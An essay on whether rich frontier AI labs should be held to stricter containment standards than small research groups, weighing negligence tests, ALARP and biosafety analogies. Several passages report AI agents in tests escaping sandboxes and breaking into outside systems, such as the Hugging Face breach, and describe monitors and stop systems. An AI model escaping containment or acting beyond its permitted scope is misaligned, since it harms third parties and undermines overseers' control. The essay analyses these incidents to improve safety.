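# Whether well-resourced frontier AI labs should be held to a higher standard of containment than small research organisations

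## What containment is, and what a higher standard could mean

Companies and research groups train and test artificial intelligence (AI) models inside computing environments that they try to seal off from the rest of the world. Containment engineering means designing, checking and monitoring those environments, and stopping them in an emergency. It takes money and skilled staff. Some organisations have plenty of both and others have hardly any, which raises an old question about the duty of care. Should the richest AI developers have to contain their models better than a university group or a small non-profit does, or should everyone who runs the same experiment meet the same standard?

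The question became pressing in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers), and five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

Biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict rules against leaks. In *What went wrong*, a CNN report from the same week, Gold pointed out that AI developers had no comparable rules.

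### The five layers of containment

Containment is easiest to understand as five layers, each with a different job.

The innermost layer of containment isolates the machine. The model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems. The sandbox restricts which files and programs the model can touch. Developers often place it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, so that a fault in the sandbox does not expose the real computer underneath. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this kind of arrangement.

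The strictest limit on an isolated machine's network access is no connection at all, which engineers call airgapping. But many tasks require a software package or a web page. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July incident that some of its research environments therefore had limited access to such things, a balance between security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company now trains its most advanced models offline and supplies them with stored web material instead. The 499 signatories of an open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want disconnection to be the default for anyone who develops, operates or tests models capable of cyberattacks, as reported in InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων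 AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

Monitoring means watching what a model does as it runs and alerting a person when something looks wrong. Other programs do much of the watching, since no staff could read the output of thousands of runs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which some tools look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and alerts go to human responders. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own product on an incident it already understood, so a live case from September is better evidence. OpenAI says that within 15 minutes the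 system flagged a training run that had reached the internet, and that a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Authority to stop a run is a separate layer of containment because an alert does not stop anything by itself. Either a person must be able and willing to end the experiment, or a program must be set up to do it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early signals and failed to act on others. In one case, responders traced an alert to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. Alderson, who writes about software security, summarises the lesson as "detection is not containment". OpenAI has since built a central stopping system. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output, and Raj (2026),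 in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that the system denies every request if it fails. But the system's speed matters only after someone decides to intervene, so it would not have helped in the earlier case, where on-call staff had decided to let the test run.

Incident response begins once the other layers have failed. Staff cut off any remaining access, replace exposed passwords, preserve the records, work out what happened and warn the victims, who may not know they have been harmed. Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real companies during tests, and two of those companies learned of it from Anthropic, InfoCom reports.

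None of these layers changes what a model is inclined to do. Alignment attempts to do that by making a model's aims match its developers' intentions, and OpenAI treats it as a separate pillar of its plan.

The case for using several independent layers is partly arithmetic. If each of three layers fails once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If all three depend on the same piece of software or the same setting, they may well fail together once in a hundred. These figures are illustrative, and real tests are riskier, because a model trying to finish a task keeps looking for gaps and evaluators run the same test many thousands of times. Anthropic found its three break-ins in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, or roughly one in every 47,000, a risk that anyone planning a single run would call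 negligible. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several.

### Why developers test with safeguards reduced

The models in these incidents lacked some of the protections that surround a released product. Released models come with classifiers, separate programs that read what goes in and out and block prohibited activity such as writing malicious software. A developer who leaves the classifiers on during a test learns how well they block, but little about what the model could do for someone who found a way round them. In a reduced-safeguard evaluation, the tester switches these protections off to measure the model's full ability. This practice is widely endorsed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates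 advanced models, reports that the policies share an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI says it ran the July tests without its usual classifiers because it needed to know the models' underlying capabilities to design safeguards for them.

When a test leaves out safeguards, the environment has to do more to contain the model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model still in development may not have completed its safety training, so its own restraint may be weak as well. Cyber tests add to the difficulty because, as Anthropic observes, they favour persistence and ingenuity in working around obstacles, traits that also make a model harder to contain. OpenAI maintains that its product guardrails would have recognised the July activity as unsafe. If so, the test setting lacked a protection that would have worked,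 and the remaining layers had to compensate.

A test of a model's full ability needs to remove only the safeguards that hold the model back from the assigned task. Testers can still watch the model and keep it away from other targets. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run a monitor that checks the model's actions against the permitted scope of the exercise, alerts a human if the model goes outside it, and ends the run. A small organisation can therefore test a model without its classifiers and still keep most of the five layers, if it can pay for them.

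### Who runs the experiments

Four kinds of organisation do this work. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest current capability and have billions of dollars in revenue or funding. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations, some small, that test a developer's model, often before release. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, run their own tests with public money. Small research organisations are academic groups, non-profits and start-ups that study or test AI models with a small staff and budget. The categories overlap, since an evaluator such as METR is also a non-profit.

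Some outsiders work on a lab's own systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first to receive deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Other outsiders bring the model into an environment they run themselves.

A single experiment can involve several of these organisations. The tests that Anthropic disclosed in July ran its models in an outside evaluator's environment, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. On August 4 the AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model, which the testers had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic plans to work with METR on an independent review. OpenAI ran its test environment itself, but the test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, which comes from a paper by Wang and colleagues. SANS Internet Storm Center's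 *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* cites that paper. Another company had developed the software that gave the agents access to packages, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour afterwards.

Any rule that sets the standard by wealth would have to specify whose wealth counts. If it is the wealth of the lab that supplies the model, a small evaluator would have to meet the standard set for a rich company. If it is the evaluator's, a lab could lower the standard for its own model by sending it to a less wealthy organisation for testing. Anthropic has avoided the problem by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to one set of practices, which it says it also follows internally.

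### Three senses of "higher standard"

A higher standard can mean stronger containment for the same experiment. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its research systems, so that engineers can find the weak points first. A university group that ran the same cyber test as OpenAI on the same model could hardly afford to do that. A rule that required these escape attempts of OpenAI but not of the university would hold OpenAI to a higher standard in this sense.

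A higher standard can also mean more proof that the containment works, which safety engineers call assurance. The lab and the small organisation might use identical sandboxes, but only the lab would have to document its precautions and open them to outside inspection. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement-learning training run, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completed tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard.

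A higher standard can also mean less excuse and heavier penalties after a failure. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and he calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, puts the penalty sought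 at $2,500 per violation. These allegations rest more on what OpenAI knew and promised than on what it could afford, and Bonta says the duty binds AI developers "like any business". Of the financial remedies, the fixed sum per violation does not vary with a company's wealth, but an order to surrender profits takes more from a company that has earned more.

The right answer may differ for the strength of containment, the proof required, and the penalties for failure. The owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether the model came from a large lab or a graduate student, which is a reason to require equally strong containment from both. Paperwork and audits have fixed costs that take up more of a small budget, so a regulator might reasonably ask for less proof from a small group whose sandbox is just as good. Penalties raise questions of blame and deterrence, since a fine that would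 close a non-profit might be negligible to a frontier lab.

The standard of care is the level of precaution that law or good practice demands, and falling below it is negligence. Due diligence consists of the checks that an organisation must make, and be able to show it made, before and during a risky activity. It includes confirming before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, as Anthropic now asks its testers to do, and recording the result. An organisation can meet the standard of care and still suffer a breach. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that neither OpenAI nor its software supplier had known of the flaw that let the agents out. Not knowing about a flaw may excuse the failure of one layer of containment, but it is a much weaker excuse for having too few safeguards behind that layer.

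There are three main views on the question. The first is that wealthy labs have a greater duty because they can more easily bear the cost of precautions. This argument often starts from the Hand formula, a test of negligence that weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm. The second is that a single standard should be set by the danger of the work, whoever does it, much as British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The third opposes a heavier duty on the largest labs because it would single out a few companies for a problem that the whole field shares. OpenAI made that complaint about California's lawsuit, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls instead for stronger standards across the industry.

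## The case for asking more of wealthy labs

The case for a heavier duty on wealthy labs begins with an excuse that only a poor organisation can offer. People often forgive someone who left out a precaution for lack of money, and they forgive less readily when the money was there. For containment, the argument runs as follows:

1. An organisation that lacks the means to take a precaution may have an excuse for leaving it out.
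2. Frontier labs have the means.
3. Frontier labs therefore do not have that excuse.
4. Regulators, courts and the public may therefore demand more of frontier labs than of small research organisations.

Lily Hay Newman came close to making this argument in WIRED in late July 2026. She wrote that security practitioners have spent two decades developing layered defences that work, but that these need continuing investments of time and money. Small businesses, poorly funded public interest groups and new organisations can struggle to find either, but with an $850 billion valuation and experienced hires, "OpenAI is not at a disadvantage on implementing security best practices". Newman thus explains why smaller organisations have an excuse and says that OpenAI has the means, which implies that OpenAI does not have the same excuse. She did not say that OpenAI owes more than other organisations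 do, so the fourth step is a reconstruction of where her reasoning could lead.

Other critics accused OpenAI of carelessness. Alex Zenla, a founder of the cloud security firm Edera, told Newman that the company's lack of paranoia seemed "kind of reckless", and the security consultant Davi Ottenheimer called its mistakes "dead simple". Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, blamed "sloppiness". If the missing precautions were as simple as these critics believe, a small organisation could probably have taken them too, and the same criticism would apply if it didn't.

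Some of the political and legal responses appeal to rules that bind everyone. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, argued that AI developers should meet the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. "Every corporation in this country that makes ..." he said (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The day before, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A ban on unauthorised access would make equal sense for a university.

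The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, singles out the top AI firms. It would make them build a shutdown switch that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). But a legislator could favour the bill because these firms have the most dangerous models, without having any view about their wealth.

### What the labs can afford

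Frontier labs have the means to meet a higher standard. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and that alone is ample. Higher figures have been reported since, but the largest are the least certain. The Business Times gave a figure above $40 billion in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. By the end of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, from Axios, had given a still higher figure, but it cited unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. For Anthropic's revenue at the end of July, Reuters relied on one unnamed source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

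Companies that develop AI inside a larger business can draw on even more money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Alphabet, which owns Google, later raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These companies already have plans for that money, so the totals are a better guide to how much they can raise and spend than to how much they have to spare.

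Staffing figures are less complete. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, had been Anthropic's entire security team in 2022. By the time of the talk, the team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double. After its own incidents in 2026, Anthropic reassigned 150 engineers, more than a small research organisation would employ in total.

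A lab's existing security measures are better evidence of its means than its revenue is. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had tightened security to protect its trade secrets. It had physically separated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, blocked internet connections from internal systems by default, and put fingerprint scanners on sensitive laboratories. It had also hired a former security chief of the software company Palantir and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board. So a year before the breach, the company could afford strict isolation and knew how to set it up. The comparison is imperfect, because research agents that need outside software are harder to isolate than stored secrets, but a claim that OpenAI lacked the means would still be very hard to believe.

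Whether a lab can afford containment depends on the precaution as well as on the lab's income. Ladish guessed that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft by the most capable governments would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He also cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which suggested that the necessary research and development might take as long as five years. He said his cost estimate was not well calibrated, and keeping a foreign spy agency out is a different problem from keeping a model in, so the figure should not be read as the price of containment. Any frontier lab can afford a monitored sandbox without internet access, but a precaution that took a third of the budget would strain even the richest lab, which might then fairly plead a lack of means too.

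### The gap between losing an excuse and owing more

Even if frontier labs can afford every precaution in dispute, it does not follow that anyone may hold them to a higher standard. Being able to pay only removes a lab's excuse for not meeting its ordinary duty. Similarly, when a library waives fines for readers who cannot pay, a rich reader still owes only the normal fine.

Similarly, suppose good practice for a certain cyber test calls for all five layers of containment. A university group can afford only three, asks for leniency, and gets it. The lab must still provide all five. It does more than the university only because the university is allowed to do less. The argument from resources gives no reason to demand more than five layers from the lab.

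This matters if a regulator rejects the university's excuse and, out of concern for the victims, requires all five layers from it too. The lab and the university would then have the same obligations, and the argument from resources would no longer justify holding the lab to a higher standard.

One can also criticise OpenAI's conduct in July without holding it to a higher standard than anyone else. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark from a team that includes Dawn Song, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Song has written that the team designed its evaluations for isolated sandboxes with tightly restricted network access. According to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews, the benchmark's developers apparently take a reasonable precaution that OpenAI may have overlooked. If that is right, a university team could manage the precaution, and the standard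 that applies to everyone already required it of OpenAI.

Wealth alone is a poor reason to hold a lab to a higher standard of containment. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, and by late September it was seeking new funding at about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. A higher valuation does not make a company's experiments more dangerous or its sandboxes weaker. A standard based on wealth would also demand more from a rich company that ran a few harmless tests than from a less wealthy one that ran thousands of dangerous ones. The case for asking more of wealthy labs must therefore rest on something that tends to accompany wealth and also bears on the risk.

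### Knowledge, control and profit

A lab that trained a model usually knows more about it than anyone else. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, reports that earlier tests showed models could escape their environments and attempt real damage, and that OpenAI was then warned that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. On July 1, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that large models might try to take control of a system because they are too eager to help.

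OpenAI also knew the general remedies. It had publicly called for network isolation and defence in depth (several independent layers of security), according to Maginative's *OpenAI calls for evolution in AI infrastructure security*. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* lists defence in depth among the company's own protections, along with "zero trust", in which no part of a system relies on another without checking it.

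A lab with this kind of knowledge does have a greater duty than one without it. A driver who knows her brakes are failing must do more than one who has no reason to suspect it, and tort law has a comparable rule for people with superior skill. But a lab can share its knowledge with people who have no money. If it tells a small evaluator how its model behaved in earlier tests, the evaluator has to act on that information too. So superior knowledge supports a duty to warn at least as strongly as it supports a duty to build a better sandbox, and a lab could warn others at very little cost.

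Some of the knowledge needed for containment does not exist yet. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that people had long expected such an incident and that the world's best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent it. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, called the breach "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely".

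These statements and Ottenheimer's view that the mistakes were simple probably concern different tasks, so they need not conflict. Nobody, whatever their budget, can yet guarantee that a capable model will never attempt a break-in. But engineers do know a good deal about keeping an experiment off the internet. Doug Turner, a director of engineering for Google's Chrome browser, told Newman that his team isolates its internal bug-finding AI services from the internet and watches them for suspicious activity. Not knowing how to build a safe model can excuse a lab for testing an unsafe one, but it is also a reason to contain that model more carefully.

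Labs often have another advantage, which is control over the schedule. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that OpenAI chose to develop the model, set the test's conditions and goals, and decided to leave the safeguards off. According to The Stack, the company was rushing to vet an unreleased model and paid too little attention to a weak point beside the sandbox. An organisation that controls its schedule can postpone a test until someone has checked the systems around it, a precaution that needs no extra equipment.

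Outsiders who work with a lab may have no such choice. When METR examined the July incident, it had six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Alderson adds that METR had data on only about 30 percent of the relevant activity until the third visit, and that the agreed terms excluded any judgement on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Although this was an investigation rather than a containment test, it shows how far a lab can set the terms for a smaller organisation. It seems fair that whoever sets the timetable should answer for haste. When an unreleased model is tested, the lab usually sets the timetable, even if a small evaluator runs the test. But a university group testing a freely available model sets its own timetable, so it has no better excuse for hurrying than OpenAI had.

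A different kind of argument is based on profit. A lab hopes to earn money from the model it tests, while the owners of outside systems bear part of the risk and get none of the earnings. This is a good argument for making the lab pay when something goes wrong, which is roughly what Hawley meant by "if you break it, you pay for it". It is a weaker argument for stronger sandboxes, because how much care a test needs depends on the harm it could do, not on who profits.

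A lab's profit motive affects how far outsiders should trust its word. Branch argues that Congress should not leave these decisions to the companies with "the greatest commercial incentive to move quickly". That incentive is a reason to ask for more evidence that the containment works, even where the sandbox itself doesn't need to be stronger.

### Spreading the cost over many runs

The number of tests an organisation runs can also justify asking it for stronger containment, because much of the cost of containment is fixed. OpenAI's plan after the July incident included network protections across its research systems, regular automated security testing, better monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents. A lab that builds these protections can use them for every test it runs, so each additional test adds little cost. A small group that bought the same protections would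 spread the cost over few tests.

The Hand formula shows how this affects the duty of care. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, considered whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour had been negligent in leaving it without an attendant. He proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

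B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the cost of a precaution should be weighed against the expected harm it avoids.

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab and a small group run the same kind of test, and each considers buying the same containment system.

| | Frontier lab | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the system | $3 million | $3 million |
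| Test runs per year | 150,000 | 300 |
| Cost per run | $20 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm avoided per run | $500 | $500 |
| Expected harm avoided per year | $75 million | $150,000 |

The lab would be negligent to go without the system, because the system would cost it $20 per run, which is less than $500. The small group would not be negligent, because its cost per run would be $10,000, even though each of its runs is just as dangerous as each of the lab's. The threshold is 6,000 runs a year, where the system costs $500 per run.

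One way to arrive at $500 is to assume that one run in 20,000 ends in a break-in that does $10 million of damage, and that the system would prevent every such break-in. Anthropic found a rate of about one in 47,000 in its own records, and at that rate the average damage would have to be $23.5 million to give the same $500.

Unlike the argument about excuses, this argument gives a reason to ask more of the wealthy lab. The lab and the small organisation face the same rule, and neither asks for leniency, but the rule requires stronger containment from the lab because the lab's precautions do more good for each dollar.

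The calculation does not depend on the lab's wealth, however. An evaluator with a modest budget that ran 10,000 tests could not leave the system out, even though a wealthy company that ran only 300 could. The formula ordinarily counts a dollar the same whoever spends it. Wealth would matter if the burden were measured by what the payer has to give up, since $3 million is 0.015 percent of $20 billion but the entire budget of a non-profit that has $3 million a year. That is a reasonable way to think about hardship, but it changes the formula.

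The small group would also lose its exemption for the most dangerous tests, where outsiders most need protection. It would have to buy the system too if the system avoided more than $10,000 of expected harm per run. With one break-in in every 20,000 runs, that would happen once the average damage per break-in exceeded $200 million.

The group would still have to take simpler precautions in the meantime. Suppose it could disconnect its test machines from every network for $30,000 a year, or $100 a run, and that this would avoid $400 of the $500 in expected harm. It would then have to disconnect them. The lab would have to do the same and also buy the full system, since spending $20 a run to remove the remaining $100 of expected harm is worthwhile. Small groups could also share a system. Twenty groups with 300 runs each would together reach the dividing line of 6,000 runs, and a twenty-first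 would take them over it.

The formula determines which precautions the small group owes if it runs its tests, but not whether it should run them at all when doing so leaves strangers exposed to a risk that the lab would have to remove. British safety law also gives safety more weight in the comparison, since it excuses a missing precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

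### Scarce specialists and other uses for the money

Containment depends on specialists, who may be too scarce for $3 million to buy the working system the example assumes. *Security on the path to AGI* is partly a recruitment notice for security engineers, and Ladish remembers having to search for people willing to enter the field. If all the frontier labs tried to hire containment engineers at once, they would take some from universities and evaluators. A heavier duty on the labs could then leave small organisations less able to contain their own experiments.

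A shortage of specialists is a less convincing explanation for the July failure, because OpenAI employed people with the right skills. Bhardwaj had built an open-source sandbox for AI agents before he joined the company, and on July 1 he gave a detailed 45-minute talk on the design of OpenAI's own sandboxes. According to The Stack, that design was not what failed. Alderson believes that any security professional he knows would have rejected the wider arrangement in a review, and he asks whether anyone at the labs listens when such people want to stop a run. Even a lab that cannot hire more specialists can give its existing ones the authority to stop an experiment.

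Automation may also ease the shortage. AI systems now sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's software found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them. A personal website is a much easier case than a research cluster, and the claim comes from the company that sells the software. People remain responsible for the important decisions at OpenAI, and in June a human decision let the test continue.

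If automation makes containment much cheaper, the gap between what large and small organisations owe will narrow. In the invented example, a system that cost less than $150,000 a year would be worth buying even for a group with 300 runs, and the group would then owe the same containment as the lab.

The other objection is that a rich company could spend the money on something else, such as research into making models safer, repairs to software other people depend on, or more data centres. But every organisation gives something up when it buys a precaution, and a small group may have to give up the research it exists to do. The price of the system already largely reflects this sacrifice. A company that can afford both the precaution and its other projects cannot justify exposing strangers to $500 of expected harm by pointing to the good uses it found for the $20 it saved.

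The objection is stronger when a precaution is so expensive that a lab really does have to choose. That could happen if the most demanding forms of containment cost anything like Ladish's third of the budget. He warned that companies that spent so much on security would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not. Requiring such expensive precautions of only the richest lab could hand the lead to a less careful rival, so it would make more sense to require them of all the leading labs together.

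## The case for one standard set by the danger of the work

The main alternative to asking more of wealthy labs is to base the precautions on the danger of the experiment alone, because people outside the lab suffer the same damage whoever ran the test. Under this standard, anyone who wants to run a dangerous cyber test must provide the containment it needs, and should not run it if they cannot afford to.

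A small organisation that cannot afford the required containment can pick a safer experiment, use a weaker model or wait until it has the money. But a company whose servers are at risk does not know about the test, gains nothing if it succeeds, and cannot ask for a richer organisation to run it instead. The company may also be unable to defend itself. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* cites a British government survey in which only 5 percent of businesses held Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, and only 34 percent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

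A lower containment standard for organisations with little money would also reward those that are poor only on paper. A lab could set up a subsidiary with hardly any money of its own and run its riskiest tests there. Competition makes this more likely. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that AI companies have a strong incentive to go without security controls unless their competitors have them too. He was talking about the global race to build better models, but a start-up trying to catch up has the same incentive.

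### The British test of reasonable precautions

The clearest official statement of this position comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law. HSE tells inspectors judging whether an employer or other duty-holder has reduced a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) that the duty-holder's ability to afford a precaution is "not a legitimate factor" in assessing its cost. Neither is the financial viability of a particular project. HSE reasons that it must give duty-holders "a level playing field", so it cannot take their size or financial position into account. A factory owner, for example, cannot justify leaving machines unguarded on the grounds that guards would make the product unprofitable.

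Cost still matters under this test. Its main authority is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The mine owner could leave out the precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

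ALARP is therefore stricter than the Hand formula, under which an organisation may leave out a precaution that costs more than the harm it avoids. Under ALARP the employer must take the precaution unless it can prove that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

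HSE has no fixed formula for the cases in between, although some of its inspectors use rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a precaution could cost up to three times as much as the benefit before the employer could refuse it. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 if the risk was low and 10 if it was high. In the notation of the Hand formula, with f for this factor, an organisation owes a precaution unless

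B > f × P × L.

If f is 1, this is the Hand formula again.

Most decisions don't require this arithmetic, because inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. An employer cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against following that practice. But a precaution doesn't become good practice just because a few employers have adopted it. Under HSE's approach, a university would not have to copy OpenAI's automated escape attempts unless a regulator had recognised them as good practice. HSE also warns that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it, so a lab that left its cyber tests unattended could not defend itself by showing that every other lab did the same.

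HSE's guidance has limits as a model for AI. It is a regulator's interpretation of the law, and the courts have the final say. It also deals mainly with risks to health, safety and welfare, so it would not obviously apply to a break-in that exposed data and injured nobody. The Sizewell factors come from nuclear safety, and nobody has shown that they suit cyber tests. But the guidance ignores an employer's finances because the people at risk need the same protection from every employer, and that reason applies readily to AI.

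### How the number of runs still matters

In the invented example, the $3 million containment system would cost the small group $10,000 per run, 20 times the $500 of expected harm it avoids. The highest Sizewell factor is 10, so the group could probably go without the system under ALARP too.

The result changes as the number of runs goes up, whether one organisation does them all or several share the system.

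| Runs per year | Cost per run | Cost divided by harm avoided | Required if the factor is 2? | Required if the factor is 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $10,000 | 20 | No | No |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | $600 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 150,000 | $20 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |

The threshold is 6,000 runs divided by the factor, which gives 6,000 runs under the Hand formula, 3,000 with a factor of 2, and 600 with a factor of 10. These figures don't depend on what the organisation earns, so a test that ignores wealth can still require more of a frontier lab than of a university group.

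A shared facility could undercut a small group's argument that containment costs too much. Suppose ten groups, each with 300 runs, shared one system and paid $1,000 per run. The cost would be twice the benefit, so any factor above 2 would require each group to use the facility. HSE counts only the costs that are "necessary and sufficient" to put a precaution in place, so a group that could buy the same protection for $1,000 could hardly claim that it cost $10,000.

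HSE's test also gives the group less room than the Hand formula to settle for a cheaper precaution. Under the Hand formula, the group could disconnect its test machines for $100 a run, avoid $400 of the $500 in harm, and stop there. HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects the duty-holder to choose the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. With a factor above 2, a group that had taken no precautions would have to use the shared facility, even though it costs $900 more per run than disconnecting the machines and avoids only another $100 of harm.

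The ratio depends on what precautions a group has already taken. If the group had already disconnected its machines, the facility would cost $1,000 to avoid the remaining $100, a ratio of 10. A regulator who used a factor of 5 would excuse the careful group but not the careless one. Requiring recognised good practice would prevent this odd result, because both groups would have to meet the same specified standard whatever they had done before.

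ALARP is thus less strict than a rule that anyone who cannot afford full containment should not run the test. If there were no cheaper way to get the same protection, it would let the small group carry on without the $3 million system, and outsiders would still face the remaining risk. HSE treats whether people should have to tolerate a risk at all as a related but separate question. Microbiologists have an institution that answers that question more firmly.

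### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. At the lowest, BSL-1, staff use ordinary laboratory practice with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At BSL-4, they work with exotic agents that can kill, often in full-body suits with their own air supply. To work with a BSL-3 pathogen such as anthrax, researchers need a certified facility, security clearances, special training and continuing medical checks, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. These requirements apply whatever a laboratory's budget, so a university that cannot afford a BSL-3 laboratory does not get to work with anthrax in a BSL-2 one.

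The right level of containment depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. The core principle of the American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is "protocol-driven risk assessment", so assessment starts with what the researchers plan to do. Spinning a live culture in a centrifuge, for instance, is more dangerous than examining a killed sample because it can throw infectious droplets into the air. The manual recommends containment for specific activities with individual pathogens, but describes these recommendations as only a starting point for a laboratory's own assessment. The sixth edition also adds an appendix on large-scale work, so the quantity of material matters to biologists much as the number of runs does in the example.

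The equivalent for AI would be to grade the danger of the whole test, not just of the model. A model that answers written questions about software flaws needs less containment than the same model given hacking tools and thousands of attempts with its safeguards off. A university group could then study a powerful model cheaply if it kept to written questions.

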